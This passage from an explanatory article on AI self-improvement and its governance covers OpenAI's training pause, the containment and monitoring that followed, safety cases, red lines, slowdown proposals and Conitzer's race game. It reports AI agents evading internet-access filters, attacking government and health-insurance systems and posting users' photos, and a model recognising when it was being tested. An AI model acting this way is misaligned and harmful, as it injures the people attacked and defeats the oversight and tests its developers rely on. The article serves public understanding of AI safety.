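OpenAI also halted some work on GPT-6 Astra in early August. Astra had taken no part in the attack, but an internal evaluation had found such large advances in coding and cybersecurity that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems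 when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, and soon began a limited release with extra safeguards.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September after an agent got around the filters that restricted its internet access and contacted a public chatbot, as Asianet Newsable reported. By then, the company had found many other incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that agents had targeted US government websites, broken into Australia's public health insurance system, and, in more than 50 cases, posted users' pictures to photo-sharing sites.

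Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief, but reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, so the pause may have lasted well over a month. Before resuming, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet. It now runs them in restricted environments on virtual machines inside an isolated network, and has added monitoring that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

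These cases still matter for self-improvement, because an automated researcher would need to run code and use a company's computers for long periods, much as these agents did. They also show that a large developer can pause training for at least some weeks and then resume. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. Its rivals did not have to wait, and Anthropic released a new model on the day news broke that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

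### Reporting, safety cases and a slower pace

Companies publish different figures on automation, if they publish any. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or the share of a model's improvement that comes from AI's ideas. The last would be the most useful for judging whether people are still steering the process.

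It would also be the hardest to report. If a researcher picks one of fifty suggestions from a model, rewrites it and makes it work, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Companies also regard such data as commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed. Even an accurate report would not stop anything, and it could miss dangers that have little to do with how much of the work is automated. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence later systems.

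Many of the researchers interviewed still favoured reporting, but they were divided over *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments. A forecaster said that the more precisely a red line is worded, the further it gets from the danger it is supposed to prevent. For example, "no AI may exceed 80 per cent on this coding test" is easy to check but has little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "no autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger but is hard to check. Others thought that compliance would be very hard to check, or that a limit would come too early and block useful work or come too late to help. One former company researcher defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see when somebody has crossed one.

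OpenAI has introduced *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. They put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that it is safe to go ahead. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

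A safety case that relies on good behaviour in tests is less convincing for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed signs of recognising when it was being tested. The company that writes the safety case also decides whether it is good enough, and loses money if it decides it is not. Outside reviewers could help with this conflict of interest, but they would face the same problem with the tests.

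In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down by agreement. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and several other heads of AI companies. OpenAI had written that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

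Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. The companies are competing for customers and investors, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut. An agreement would need a way to check that nobody was secretly speeding up, which is difficult when the relevant models may be used only inside the company. Some people would prefer a court to enforce the limit. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and invited Altman to join the request. Nonprofits in California sued five groups of developers, seeking among other things to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

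### Whether to start if a rival might

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity flaws to understanding in depth how to align much more advanced systems. Someone also wanted a guarantee that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

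Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people imagined different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. Still others feared AI whose ideas would be beyond human understanding, so people couldn't give it useful feedback. Better cybersecurity might be enough for the first outcome but not for the other two.

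One popular answer is to have AI do the alignment research as well. Conitzer objects that people would still have to build the system that takes over this research, and get it right without its help. He thinks the idea is better than nothing if self-improvement is going to start anyway.

He then uses a simple game to examine the argument that a company might as well start because its rival will. Two parties each choose whether to start. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both. If neither starts, both get 0. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*.

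If both start, the result depends on how their risks are related. If the risks add up, each party gets 1 − 2*r*. If either every such process ends in disaster or none does, a second one adds no danger and each party gets 1 − *r*. Conitzer suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

| Damage *r* | Only one starts: starter / other | Both start, risks add up | Both start, same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
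| 1/4 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.5 each | 0.75 each |
| 3/4 | 0.25 / −0.75 | −0.5 each | 0.25 each |
| 3/2 | −0.5 / −1.5 | −2 each | −0.5 each |

If the risks add together, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. When *r* is 1/4, both should start, and both are better off. When *r* is 3/4, each still gains by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The parties face this *Prisoner's Dilemma* whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, starting is a mistake, and neither party needs an agreement to hold back.

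If the danger is the same however many parties start, there is no Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of *r*. But when *r* is above 1, both parties may start and keep going even though both would be better off if neither did. When *r* is 3/2, a party whose rival has started gets −0.5 if it also starts and −1.5 if it does not, so it starts. If neither has started, neither has a reason to. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that might be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suggests that habit could lead them into this situation, because they always used to light small candles and today only very large ones are available.

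With the same payoffs, "they might do it anyway" is a weaker excuse for starting the more dangerous the process is. If the rival will start with probability *p*, a party that waits loses *pr* on average, so starting is better only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*r*. At a damage of 3/2, the chance that the rival will start must be more than one in three. At a damage of 10, it must be more than 90 per cent.

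The parties may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one company believes that *r* is 1/4 and another believes it is 3/2, and both think the risk doesn't depend on how many companies start. The optimistic company starts, which gives the pessimistic one a reason to follow. They would agree to hold back only if the optimistic company changed its mind or accepted some outside pressure, and better evidence about the risk could matter more than a promise.

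The game also treats starting as a single decision. Conitzer admits this is a simplification, since companies are automating research one task at a time. He suggests that people could create a clear decision by agreeing on a red line, but they would first have to work out how to word it.
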